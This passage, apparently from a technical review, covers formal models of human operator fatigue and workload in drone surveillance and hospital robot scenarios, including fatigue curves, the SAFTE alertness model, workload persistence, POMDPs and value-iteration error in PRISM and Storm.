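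The starting accuracy is also the same at 10 a.m. and 4 a.m., and whether the operator slept well or not at all. Adding these effects would require replacing k with a variable that tracks real time. Two research groups have built such models, one based on minutes of effort and rest and the other on hours awake.

### Fatigue that builds with effort and fades with rest

Lestingi, at the Politecnico di Milano, and her co-workers use hybrid automata to model robots that escort or assist people in hospitals. Like a Markov model, a hybrid automaton jumps between a limited number of modes, such as "walking" and "resting", but within each mode, quantities also change continuously according to a differential equation. In the stochastic version, some of the jumps are random. The robot, its battery, the patient and the controller each have an automaton, and these synchronise on shared events, much as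 the drone and its operator share actions.

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, describe fatigue as a number F between 0 (fully recovered) and 1 (exhausted):

- F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀) · e^(−λt) while walking
- F(t) = F₀ · e^(−μt) while resting

Here t is the time since the person last started or stopped, F₀ is the fatigue they had at that moment, and λ and μ set the speeds of tiring and recovery. While someone walks, the remaining distance to exhaustion shrinks by the same fraction every second; while they rest, the fatigue itself does. In differential form, F rises at the rate λ(1 − F) and falls at the rate μF. (Anyone who rebuilds the model should start from these curves. The derivative printed for walking, F₀λe^(−λt), would keep a person who starts fresh at zero fatigue for ever.)

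F approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the longest possible non-stop walk depends on how close to 1 F must be for the operator to count as exhausted. With λ = 0.005 per second, this paper puts that walk at about 23 minutes, when F is 0.999. For the same λ, *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020), which uses an earlier and simpler model, puts it at about 15 minutes, when F is 0.989.

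In the earlier model, a robot leads a patient along an endless corridor and stops or starts at random, regardless of the patient's fatigue. The probability that the patient collapses while the robot is moving is negligible for the first 5 minutes and passes 90% after 2 hours. The later model adds a controller that monitors fatigue. It halts the pair when F exceeds 0.9 and lets them continue once F falls to 0.3. The mission is to bring one patient through a T-shaped hallway to a doctor's office within a time limit.

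| Patient | Walking speed | λ | μ | Longest non-stop walk | Time limit | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 18 cm/s | 0.005 | 0.005 | 23 min | 300 s | 0.717 to 0.817 |
| Elderly, healthy | 8 cm/s | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 14 min | 300 s | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 5 cm/s | 0.025 | 0.001 | 4.6 min | 1,000 s | below 0.098 |

The equations account for the last row. The patient with respiratory disease reaches F = 0.9 after ln(10)/0.025 ≈ 92 seconds of walking, or less than 5 metres. Recovering to F = 0.3 takes ln(3)/0.001 ≈ 1,100 seconds, so a single rest lasts longer than the time limit. Fatigue never stops the two healthy patients, so their failures presumably come from what Lestingi and colleagues call free will, a random chance that a person ignores the robot or stops of their own accord. This may be why the elderly patient does no worse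 than the young one.

Models with continuously varying quantities have no finite table of states to solve, so both papers use statistical model checking, which gives results as intervals. They run it in Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. The intervals for the two healthy patients are 0.1 wide, and by Okamoto's bound about 740 runs would be enough for that width at 95% confidence. The analysis took about 1 minute for the young patient, 1.5 minutes for the elderly one and 11.5 minutes for the third, whose runs are longer and pass through 2.9 million states instead of 213,000. It ran on a machine with 128 cores but used only about 120 megabytes of memory. Lestingi and colleagues ran the whole corridor experiment on a two-core Mac in about 10 minutes.

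This takes little effort, but each run of the checker only estimates how well one fixed controller performs. To find better values than 0.9 and 0.3, a designer has to change them and run the check again, whereas PRISM finds the drone's best strategy directly by solving an MDP.

More recent versions no longer use one curve per type of patient. *Specification, Stochastic Modeling and Analysis of Interactive Service Robotic Applications*, by Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, makes the fatigue parameters random, with distributions that depend on age and health, and compares the computed results with trials on a real robot. *Analyzing the Impact of Human Errors on Interactive Service Robotic Scenarios*, by Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, adds human errors. Designers set how likely these errors are by choosing a behavioural profile, such as "inattentive", separately from the fatigue profile.

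All of this concerns tired legs. In the hospital model, F decides whether someone can go on walking and has no effect on the quality of their judgement. To borrow the curve for the drone's operator, a modeller would have to add a link, for instance

accuracy = p(0) · [1 − (1 − f) · F]

which gives full accuracy at F = 0 and the step rule's discount at F = 1. At F = 0.5 and f = 0.7, an average accuracy of 0.85 would fall to 0.72. F would rise with each attempt and decline with each leg of flight. Rounded to eleven levels, it would take up no more room in PRISM than the counter does at T = 10, so recovery need not make the model larger. The difficulty is that λ and μ would need new values, because nobody can read mental recovery off a walking test.

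### Sleep, time of day and the speed of a decision

Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, model an operator who looks at evidence from a drone and decides whether a region contains an anomaly. For fatigue they adopt SAFTE, a model from military sleep research. It pictures alertness as a reservoir that drains while a person is awake and refills during sleep, with a daily rhythm on top. The result is a percentage called task effectiveness:

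TE = 100 · (1 − D) + (a₁ + a₂D) · [cos(2π(h − p)/24) + β · cos(4π(h − p − p′)/24)]

D is the drained share of the reservoir, and h is the time of day in hours. The reservoir holds 2,880 units and loses half a unit per minute. The formula as written assumes that the person woke up with a full reservoir, so D is the number of hours awake divided by 96. The other default values are a₁ = 7, a₂ = 5, β = 0.5, p = 18 (the hour at which the 24-hour rhythm peaks) and p′ = 3 (an offset for a second, 12-hour rhythm).

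For an operator who gets up at six in the morning and stays up, it gives:

| Time | Hours awake | TE |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 4 | 95 |
| 15:00 | 9 | 92 |
| 18:00 | 12 | 95 |
| 04:00 | 22 | 67 |

TE dips slightly in the afternoon and sharply before dawn, when the drained sleep reservoir and the daily rhythm both lower it. Srivastava and colleagues divide reaction times by TE, so a decision that takes a fully rested person 2 seconds takes the tired operator 3 seconds at four in the morning.

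To get from slowness to accuracy they use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options. Evidence x accumulates noisily over time:

dx = v · dt + σ · dW

The drift rate v is how much the operator learns per unit of time, dW is random jitter, and σ (not a strategy here) is the size of the jitter. An operator with no prior leaning who must answer after time t picks the option that x favours, and is right with probability Φ(v√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Srivastava and colleagues set v = 0.3 and σ = 1 in their example, which gives an accuracy of 0.83 after 10 time units, 0.85 after 12 and 0.97 after 40. The drone file does not link accuracy to looking time.

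Fatigue enters this model in two places. One is the delay before the operator starts to take in evidence, which the model divides by TE. At the target workload, the delay is about 1.2 time units for a rested operator and would be 1.8 at four in the morning. When the operator looks for twelve time units, the longer delay lowers accuracy only from 0.838 to 0.831.

Fatigue should lower accuracy mainly by reducing the drift rate v, because a tired person takes in less evidence per second, but the published formula raises v instead. Srivastava and colleagues choose the tired drift rate so that the average decision time of an operator free to take their time grows by the factor 1/TE. They also assume that this operator stops at a threshold of evidence that balances the penalties for delay and error, and they approximate that threshold as proportional to v. Under this approximation, an operator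 who gathers evidence more slowly also stops at a lower threshold, and the average decision time is a constant multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that increases with v. A longer decision time therefore requires a higher v. If the factor is 0.5 for a rested operator, a TE of 67% raises the drift rate by a third.

Keeping the threshold fixed would remove the problem. For a careful operator with a high threshold, the average decision time is close to the threshold divided by v, so making decisions take 1/TE times as long means multiplying v by TE. Reducing v from 0.3 to 0.3 · 0.67 lowers accuracy after twelve time units from 0.85 to about 0.76, which is equivalent to multiplying accuracy by roughly 0.89. On these assumptions, staying up all night lowers accuracy less than processing ten images does in Feng and colleagues' model, which uses a factor of 0.7.

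Srivastava and colleagues don't use a model checker. Before each task, their program plans five tasks ahead to work out how long the operator should spend on it. The program holds TE constant over those five tasks because alertness changes over hours and a decision takes seconds, so modelling the effect of sleep adds no state variable and almost no computation. They illustrate the method with a single simulated run in which workload and memory also play a part, and give no separate figure for the effect of fatigue.

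The same shortcut would work for the drone. The reservoir loses only about half a percentage point during a half-hour flight, so a planner could compute TE once at take-off, use it to set p(0), and let T and f represent the decline during the watch. At four in the morning, the average accuracy would start at 0.76 instead of 0.85. After the threshold it would fall to 0.53, and each visit would need 0.89 repeats instead of 0.68. This assumes that the effects of a short night and a long watch multiply, which none of these models tests.

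## How workload changes the operator's accuracy

Fatigue builds up over the mission, but workload in the drone model can change from one image to the next. Before each attempt, workload is set to low or high with probability 1/2 each. The operator is less accurate under high workload, so Feng and colleagues require p_l ≥ p_h at every stage of fatigue, where p_l and p_h are the accuracies under low and high workload. They acknowledge that real workload depends on factors such as the phase of the mission and the number of drones the operator supervises, but they chose equal probabilities to keep the model small and its results easy to interpret.

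### Why only the average counts

If workload is high with probability p, the average accuracy is

q = (1 − p) · p_l + p · p_h

Because the workload level is drawn afresh each time, only the average of the two accuracies affects the mission. Operators with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, or 0.85 at both levels all give the same expected mission time, the same chances of one, two or three repeat loiters, and the same best route for the drone. Fatigue doesn't change this, because it works the same way at both levels.

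Feng and colleagues conclude from one of their charts that a larger gap between the operator's accuracy at low workload (p_l) and at high workload (p_h) makes the mission longer. This is true if p_l stays fixed and p_h falls, because the average accuracy then falls too, but it isn't true in general. Their other charts include one operator with accuracies of 0.3 and 0.1 and another with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.1. The first has twice the gap but a higher average, and when rested needs 4 repeat loiters per visit, while the second needs 5.7.

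The gap between an operator's accuracy at low and high workload matters to a planner who can change p. At p = 0.5, an operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and one with accuracies of 1.0 and 0.7 both have q = 0.85, so they are identical in the model. Removing high workload altogether would raise q to 0.9 for the first operator and to 1.0 for the second, a gain three times as large.

One line in PRISM's stochastic game version of the model is wrong and should be corrected before reuse. It sets the verdict to good for both outcomes of a tired operator's attempt under high workload. With accuracies of 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and a fatigue discount of 0.7, the error raises the tired operator's average accuracy from 0.595 to 0.815 and makes high workload improve their results.

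### When workload lasts

If another task distracts the operator during one attempt, it may well still be distracting them after a loiter of 10 time units. A new, independent draw of the workload is more plausible after a flight, which takes at least 60 time units.

If the level instead lasts for the whole stay, the mean number of repeats is the average of (1 − p_l)/p_l and (1 − p_h)/p_h.

| Accuracy (low, high workload) | Average q | Repeats with fresh draws | Repeats if workload lasts |
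|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| 1.0, 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.176 | 0.214 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 5.00 |

In the last row, a visit takes an average of 1 repeat under low workload and 9 under high workload. If workload is redrawn for each attempt, an operator who fails under high workload has an even chance of low workload on the next attempt. If workload lasts for the whole visit, their accuracy stays at 0.1 until they succeed. Lasting workload therefore raises the drone's average circling time from 23 to 50 units per visit.

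The size of the effect follows from a short formula. If d is half the gap between the accuracies, lasting workload multiplies the average number of attempts per good image by

1 / (1 − (d/q)²)

This factor is 1.003 for accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, and 1.8 for 0.5 and 0.1. Persistence therefore matters when the gap between the accuracies is large compared with the average, and a planner with a competent operator can ignore it. When workload persists, Feng and colleagues' remark about the gap holds even at a fixed average. Fatigue doesn't change the factor, because it reduces d and q in the same proportion.

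Real workload probably lies between two extremes: being redrawn before every repeat attempt and never being redrawn. Let c be the probability that the model redraws the workload before a repeat attempt rather than keeping the old level. For accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1, the mean number of repeats is 2.33 at c = 1, 2.71 at c = 0.5, 3.93 at c = 0.1 and 5 at c = 0. Assuming a fresh draw every time therefore causes much error only when workload is rarely redrawn.

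In an experiment in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watch seven-second clips of a drone swarm in which one drone vanishes, report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The analysis assumes that accuracy and rated workload depend only on the swarm sizes in the current and previous clips. A Markov model can represent this kind of carry-over by keeping the previous workload level in the state.

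A workload level could also last for the entire mission instead of one stay. On a fixed route, and without fatigue, this does not change the expected time, but mission times vary much more. With accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1 and five stops, half of the missions would average 5 repeats and the other half 45. The overall mean is still 25, but it would be of little use to a planner with a deadline.

### What the drone can know about workload

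The PRISM file for the small map, like the one for the full mission, resets workload to 0 before the drone picks a road, so the drone's strategy cannot depend on workload.

To make workload last past the release, a modeller has to remove that reset. But a strategy for an MDP may use everything in the state, so the model checker would find rules such as "take r9 if the operator is busy and r1 if not", even though a real drone can't see how busy the operator feels.

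For example, suppose an operator whose accuracy is 0.5 under low workload and 0.1 under high workload has just accepted an image, and their workload will stay the same until the next image. The drone can take a direct road with one more waypoint, or a detour that is 30 units longer and has no waypoints. The extra waypoint adds an average of 10 units of loitering if workload is low and 90 if it is high.

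With workload in the state, the ordinary MDP's best strategy takes the direct road when workload is low and the detour when it is high, for an average extra cost of 20 units. A drone without a sensor on the operator cannot achieve this average. If it had no information about workload, it would always take the detour, which costs 30 units, because the direct road costs 50 on average. It can do slightly better by counting the bad images at the last waypoint. If the operator accepted the first image, the probability that workload is high is only 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1/6, so the direct road is better, at an average of 23.3 units. After even one bad image, that probability is at least 26%, and the detour is better. The operator accepts the first image 30% of the time, so the average cost of this strategy is 28 units.

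A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) gives the right answer here. It adds two things to the MDP (S, s̄, A, δ), a set O of observations and a function obs that assigns an observation to each state. States with the same observation look identical to the drone, so its strategy may depend only on the actions and observations so far. All that it needs from this history is a belief b, which gives the probability of being in each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

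b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) · δ(s, a)(s′) if obs(s′) = o, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all states s, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The probability of 1/6 in the example is a belief of this kind.

A POMDP takes more computation to solve than an MDP, because an MDP has one Bellman equation per state while a POMDP has one per belief, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. For missions of unlimited length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the drone can reach its target with a probability of at least, say, 0.9. PRISM and Storm accept POMDPs, but in general they approximate the answer, for instance by solving the equations on a grid of beliefs.

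With two workload levels and everything else visible, the belief is a single number, the probability that workload is high. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for each visible situation, which seems manageable for a model with 60,000 states. The grid grows quickly with more hidden variables. If workload, trust and boredom were all hidden, with two levels each, their eight combinations would need 19,448 grid points for each visible situation.

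### Measuring workload

The drone would not have to estimate the operator's workload if an instrument could report it, but researchers disagree about what such an instrument should measure. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, workload has no commonly accepted formal definition. Most accounts compare the mental resources a task requires with those the person has available. Some critics call workload a folk concept with little science behind it, while its defenders point to a large body of experiments.

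The usual way to rate workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people score a task for mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used it with people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles. Adding vibration or other touch signals to a visual display improved participants' awareness of the situation without raising their workload scores.

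People normally fill in the questionnaire after a task, so it gives one score for the whole period. In *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Moore, Ivie and colleagues (2014) object that such a score combines workload from different times. A modeller could not use it to determine whether workload changes between two loiters or lasts for the whole stay, which the persistence calculation needs. Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity can be measured continuously, but they also respond to things other than workload.

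Another measure is utilisation, the share of time the operator spends on tasks. An analyst can compute it from a log or a model of the mission, without asking the operator anything. However, it counts a minute of hard thinking the same as a minute of routine checking.

Researchers also infer workload from performance, which the survey considers risky for two reasons. People try harder when a task gets harder, so their performance can hold steady while their workload rises. Performance can also fall when workload is very low, possibly because the operator gets bored and stops watching closely. For the drone model, inferring workload from accuracy would also be circular, because the analyst would have to assume the relationship between workload and accuracy that the model needs as an input.

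The evidence on low workload also conflicts with the rule p_l ≥ p_h. A third level, "idle", with its own lower accuracy would resolve the conflict but add one more value to the workload variable. As long as the model draws the level at random before each attempt, the extra level only changes the operator's average accuracy. It becomes important if a planner can influence workload, because the least busy operator may not be the best choice.

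### One operator with several vehicles

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme had 64 people direct simulated vehicles through a search-and-rescue mission. Each person ran the mission with two, four, six and eight vehicles, in varying order. The vehicles had to collect objects from a building within eight minutes, and any vehicle still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a given US city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image.

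Participants collected more objects with larger teams, up to six vehicles, but the number collected did not differ significantly between six and eight (p = 0.663). They also lost more vehicles as the team grew from two to four (p = 0.003) and from four to six (p = 0.033), while losses did not differ significantly between six and eight.

Crandall and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. One suggested cities on the map and was right about 70 to 75% of the time, and the other let the vehicles choose some destinations themselves. Only the two together significantly increased the number of objects compared with no help. The number of vehicles lost rose with team size, and nothing in these losses suggests that help made the large teams safe.

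These results support the idea that operators perform worse when they supervise more vehicles, but they don't provide a value for p_h. The experiment measured the number of objects and the number of vehicles lost, and a participant can lose a vehicle without making a wrong judgement. Over eight minutes, a participant can give each vehicle an average of one minute of attention when there are eight vehicles, compared with four minutes when there are two. Some vehicles may have been lost because the participant didn't attend to them in time.

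Operators have since supervised far larger groups. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating drone operations, cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots. The operator's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. By contrast, US rules for small civil drones allow a person to fly only one at a time without a waiver.

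### Letting the number of vehicles set the workload

Feng and colleagues name the number of drones as a cause of workload, and list the control of several drones by one operator as future work. Two quantities from the research on robot teams suggest how to connect them. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to a vehicle before it can carry on, and neglect time (NT) is how long it then performs acceptably alone. A simple estimate of the number of vehicles one person can handle, known as fan-out, is

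fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT

*FleetScape* (2026), which describes an interface for supervising drone fleets, mentions a version that uses activity time, or how long a drone stays usefully busy.

Suppose that each image takes the operator 20 time units and each drone then flies for 120 units before it sends another. (The 20 is an invented figure, because in PRISM's file the operator answers instantly.) One drone takes up u = 20/140 = 1/7 of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 7. Now let workload be high whenever at least one other drone also needs attention. If N drones make their demands independently, the chance of this is

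p = 1 − (1 − u)^(N−1)

| Drones | Operator's utilisation | Chance of high workload | Repeats per visit (accuracies 0.9 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.54 | 0.18 |

With these numbers, Feng and colleagues' even draw corresponds to an operator with five or six drones. Going from one drone to six adds only 0.07 repeats per visit, or less than one unit of loiter time. Most of the delay in a large team would come from drones waiting their turn, which the file cannot represent. The formula also ignores a feedback loop in which bad images take up more of the operator's attention, which raises workload and produces more bad images. This loop would have a large effect on an operator with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1.

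Crandall and colleagues consider interaction time and neglect time too crude to predict how a team behaves. They instead model how each vehicle's situation changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to switch between vehicles, and which vehicle the operator picks next. They estimate all of this from logs, then run the simulation 5,000 times. For participants without help, the simulated number of objects almost matched the observed number, and the simulated losses were slightly too high for teams of six and eight. The simulation was built from the same participants' logs, so the close match is a check on its consistency.

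A modeller could also give PRISM one module per drone and a single operator module, with a formula that sets the workload level by counting the images waiting. This would remove part of the problem of hidden workload, because the computer that controls the drones can count waiting images even though it can't observe the operator's mental state. But the model grows quickly as drones are added. Each drone has 63 positions, so four drones have about 16 million combinations of positions, and six have about 6 × 10¹⁰, more than the 10¹⁰ states that Feng and colleagues give as PRISM's capacity.

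### Workload profiles for a search-and-rescue crew

Gledhill, Mercer and Goodrich, at Brigham Young University, used a model checker to compute workload from a description of a crew's work. *Modeling UASs for Role Fusion and Human Machine Interface Optimization* describes a team that searches for lost people in the wilderness with a drone, or unmanned aerial system (UAS). The team consists of a mission manager, a vehicle operator and a video operator, and each operator has a computer interface. In the model, every person, interface and vehicle is a state machine that reacts to signals from the others, and another state machine represents the command of the wider search. The long-term aim is to find roles that one person could combine.

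The model is a Java program that the group runs in Java Pathfinder, a model checker that explores each possible next event. It can, for example, test a battery failure at many moments, though each added moment enlarges the search. The model assigns no probabilities to these events, so it can show that a peak in workload is possible but not how likely it is.

Moore and colleagues extended the model to record three kinds of workload for each person:

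- resource workload, from the signals that reach the person. Hearing a radio call while watching video is manageable, but two radio calls at once compete for the same channel.
- decision workload, from the number of actions open to the person.
- temporal workload, from the time that the person's current action takes.

A workload profile plots workload over time. Moore and colleagues examined two scenarios. In the first, the video operator finds the target on an uneventful flight. Workload is low to moderate for the first 40 time steps, apart from a small rise at the start while the crew exchange the information they need. It then rises sharply because the operators and their interfaces are constantly exchanging information.

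In the second scenario, the battery fails quickly, and the vehicle operator can't land the drone before it crashes. Temporal workload spikes immediately and returns to normal within five steps. A second, unexpected spike led the group to find an error in their simulator, which they fixed.

The only test so far is whether the workload peaks occur where Moore and colleagues would expect them, which they call a weak level of validity. They leave searching for new scenarios with extreme workload and comparing the results with what real crews report to future work.

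The profiles could still improve on the drone model's coin toss. Feng and colleagues mention the mission phase as one cause of workload, and a profile indicates which phases are busy. The drone's current phase is usually known, so its strategy could account for busy phases without reading a hidden state. But the plots have no units, and Moore and colleagues scaled each kind of workload separately. A modeller would have to decide how high a peak must be to count as high workload, and then measure in experiments how much accuracy an operator loses under high workload.

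## Computing the expected mission time

Fatigue and workload change how often the drone loiters. To find out how much this delays the whole mission, a planner gives the model checker the query

`R{"time"}min=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]`

### Reading the query

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `R` | the expected total of a reward structure (`P` would mean a probability) |
| `{"time"}` | the reward structure to add up: 10 for each loiter, 60 for each leg |
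| `min` | the smallest value that any strategy of the drone can achieve |
| `=?` | return the number |
| `F` | "eventually": keep adding until the condition that follows is true |
| `w1&w2&w6` | the drone has visited w1, w2 and w6 |

The drone can visit the three waypoints in any order. Because a waypoint counts as visited on arrival, the expected mission time excludes any loitering over the last one. To include it, a modeller would have to mark a waypoint as visited only when the operator accepts an image.

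Replacing `min=?` with a bound, as in `R{"time"}<=500 [ F w1&w2&w6 ]`, gives a yes-or-no answer. Under the definition that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, the answer is yes only if every strategy keeps the expected time within 500. On this map the answer is always no, because one strategy is to fly back and forth between r1 and r2 forever. To find out whether some strategy stays within 500, the planner has to compute the minimum expected time and compare it with 500.

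A path that never reaches the target counts as infinitely long, so any nonzero probability of such a path makes the expected time infinite. If an operator abandoned one mission in a hundred, the expected time would be infinite however fast the other 99 were. The `min` query therefore returns infinity when no strategy reaches the target with probability 1. The `max` query returns infinity if at least one strategy has a nonzero probability of never reaching it.

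### The small map by hand

The roads on the small map are one-way, so we can solve its Bellman equations backwards from the finish. The query there is `R{"time"}min=? [ F "end" ]`, where `"end"` is a label for the finish. Let V(i) be the smallest expected time from arrival at stop i, and let m again be the mean number of repeat loiters per stop, at 1 unit each. Then

- V(6) = m + 3
- V(5) = m + 2
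- V(4) = m + min(1 + V(5), 2 + V(6)) = 3 + 2m
- V(3) = m + 5 + V(6) = 8 + 2m
- V(2) = m + 2 + V(4) = 5 + 3m
- V(1) = m + min(1 + V(2), 2 + V(3)) = 6 + 4m, as long as m is at most 4
- V(start) = m + min(6, 2 + V(1)) = 6 + m

The fastest plan is to take road a straight to the finish. Here are all four routes for a rested operator (m = 0.176) and for one who is tired from the start (m = 0.681).

| Route | Expected time | Rested | Tired |
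|---|---|---|---|
| direct (a) | 6 + m | 6.18 | 6.68 |
| middle (b, c, e, g, i) | 8 + 5m | 8.88 | 11.40 |
| middle, ending by h and j | 10 + 5m | 10.88 | 13.40 |
| long (b, d, f, j) | 12 + 4m | 12.71 | 14.72 |

PRISM's file reproduces the last column if K is 0, which puts the fatigue threshold at zero attempts.

Fatigue adds about half a unit per stop, so it delays the middle route by 2.52 units and the long route by 2.02. The long route would be faster than the middle one only if m exceeded 4, which means an average accuracy below 0.2. Road a is fastest for every operator, so a planner who cares only about time can choose a route here without an operator model. Road a is also the riskiest (see the next section).

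### Value iteration and when to stop it

On the surveillance map the drone can fly in circles, so no waypoint comes last and the tool has to iterate. The small map is convenient for seeing what happens in each round. To keep the arithmetic short, let each attempt be one step. With probability 0.15 the image is bad and the drone loiters for 1 unit, and with probability 0.85 it is good and the drone flies to the next stop. For the start, this gives the update

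V(start) ← 0.15 · (1 + V(start)) + 0.85 · min(6, 2 + V(1))

The other stops have similar updates. All values begin at 0, and each round uses the values from the round before.

| Round | V(start) | Road that looks faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | b |
| 2 | 2.98 | b |
| 3 | 4.61 | b |
| 4 | 5.89 | b |
| 5 | 6.13 | a |
| 6 | 6.17 | a |

After n rounds, V(start) is the smallest expected time the drone can spend in its first n steps. Road b begins with short legs, so it looks faster until the fifth round. Stopping after the fourth round would underestimate the time by less than 5%, but it would also send the drone down road b, where the mission takes at least 8.88 units instead of 6.18.

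When value iteration stops because the values have almost stopped changing, the remaining error in the loiter time at a single waypoint is exactly m times the last change. With an average accuracy of 0.85, the error is 0.18 times the last change. It is 8.5 times the last change for the least accurate operator on Feng and colleagues' charts when that operator is tired, and it would be 999 times with an accuracy of 0.001. With a tolerance of one millionth, none of these errors would matter to a mission planner. Errors can be serious in models where progress is much rarer, but *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that ordinary value iteration has stayed within the requested error on most case studies so far.

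A loose tolerance is a more practical danger. When Volk and colleagues raised Storm's tolerance from the default 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the computed chance of winning their board game fell from 0.631 to 0.582.

Some MDP problems have a guaranteed stopping rule because they discount the future, counting each step γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the standard result that each round of such a problem shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. Once the values change by at most ε in a round, the strategy computed from them is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best. This bound is 198ε for γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Mission time has γ = 1, because a minute at the end of the flight counts as much as a minute at the start, so this stopping rule does not apply.

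The sound methods for totals without discounting differ in how they find the upper bound. Interval iteration uses a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. For a probability, this sequence can start at 1, but an expected time has no such fixed maximum, so the tool must first compute an upper bound. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) instead derives upper bounds during the iteration and moves the values further in each round. The paper compares a Storm implementation of this method with interval iteration on 130 combinations of model and property.

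Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary loop until the values settle, guesses an upper bound slightly above them, and tests the guess with one more round. For example, the loiter time per visit on the surveillance map satisfies x = 0.15 · (10 + x), so it is 1.765. If the loop stops at 1.75 and the guess is 1.80, putting 1.80 into the right-hand side gives 1.77, which is lower, so the true value cannot exceed 1.80. A guess of 1.76 gives 1.764, which is higher, so the guess fails and the tool has to try again. In difficult cases, repeated failures can make this method slower than the other two. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) extends the idea to models of recursive programs and makes better guesses by raising some values more than others.

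Policy iteration avoids the stopping problem. It computes the expected times of one strategy exactly, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and ends when no switch helps. Storm also implements this method, and Volk and colleagues got the same result with it as with ordinary and optimistic value iteration, though the running times differed.

Interval iteration also needs the equations to have only one solution, and PRISM's surveillance file can violate this if a planner extends the query to all six waypoints. Once the drone has covered w1, w2 and w6, a command in the file allows the operator to stop work. After that, the model can repeat an idle step that takes no time. Suppose that only w3 is left and the drone is at r6, one leg away. If the operator has stopped, the equation for this state is

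V = min(V, 60)

because the drone can either idle for free or fly on. Every number from 0 to 60 solves this equation, and value iteration from 0 stays at 0, although the drone needs 60 units to get there. A tool that doesn't treat such loops separately would report a mission time that is too short. The simplest remedy is to list all six waypoints in the guard of the stop command.

### The 2015 results

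Feng and colleagues computed the minimum expected time to cover all six waypoints. In one chart, they varied the fatigue threshold T and the fatigue discount f, with the accuracies under low and high workload fixed at 0.9 and 0.8. The expected time fell as T rose and as f approached 1, the value at which fatigue has no effect. In another chart, they fixed T at 10 and f at 0.7 and varied the two accuracies. Raising either accuracy shortened the expected time.

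These trends follow directly from the rules of the model, so the charts are mainly useful for showing the size of each effect, which we can also estimate by hand. The shortest route over the full map visits the waypoints in the order w1, w2, w3, w4, w5, w6. It has eight legs, or 480 units of flight, and requires the operator to accept five images. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and f = 0.7, fatigue raises the loitering per image from 1.8 to 6.8 units. The extra 5 units are a twelfth of a leg. Even an operator who is tired from the start lengthens the mission by only 5%, from 489 units to 514.

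With T = 10, the delay on this route almost disappears, because five good images take 5.9 attempts on average and the chance of needing more than ten is about 0.1%. Fatigue can then affect the mission only if the operator's choice of roads forces the drone to make extra visits.

A harsher fatigue discount would lengthen the mission. Feng and colleagues let the discount f go down to 0.2 on a chart for their stochastic game. An operator that tired from the start would add 49 time units per image and bring the six-waypoint mission to about 724.

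The initial accuracies can vary more. The table below uses four pairs from Feng and colleagues' charts, with T = 10 and f = 0.7, on the assumption that the operator picks the roads this route needs.

| Accuracy (low, high workload) | Expected loiter time | Expected mission time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 9 | 489 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 70 | 550 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 264 | 744 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 383 | 863 |

An operator in the last row needs about 43 attempts to get five good images, so most of the attempts come after the threshold. Without fatigue, the loiter time would be 283 units, so fatigue adds 100 units for this operator. It adds practically nothing for the operator in the first row, even though both have the same T and f. Whether fatigue matters therefore depends on the operator's accuracy, which a planner has to look at first.

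The choice of roads can add more time than either. Suppose w6 is the last waypoint left and the drone is at w5, where the operator in PRISM's file picks each of three roads with probability 1/3. The right road, r3, takes 120 units. The operator picks a wrong road twice on average before picking r3, so a drone that returns to w5 after each wrong choice needs an average of 365 units instead of 120. If the operator is tired throughout, the average rises only to 380.

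Feng and colleagues give an example with operators whose habits are certain. The drone starts at w1 and must cover w2 and w6 using as little fuel as possible, and each leg uses one unit. One operator always avoids the restricted zones and picks r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The best plan for this operator goes to w6 first, returns through w1 and ends at w2, using 8 units of fuel. Another operator picks r7 at w2, which leads through a restricted zone, and the best plan for this operator uses 5 units. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the two missions take 485 and 304 units of time. The plan for the first operator also depends on an unstated habit at w5. If that operator picked r3 there more than two-thirds of the time, flying to w2 first and then reaching w6 through w5 would use less fuel on average.

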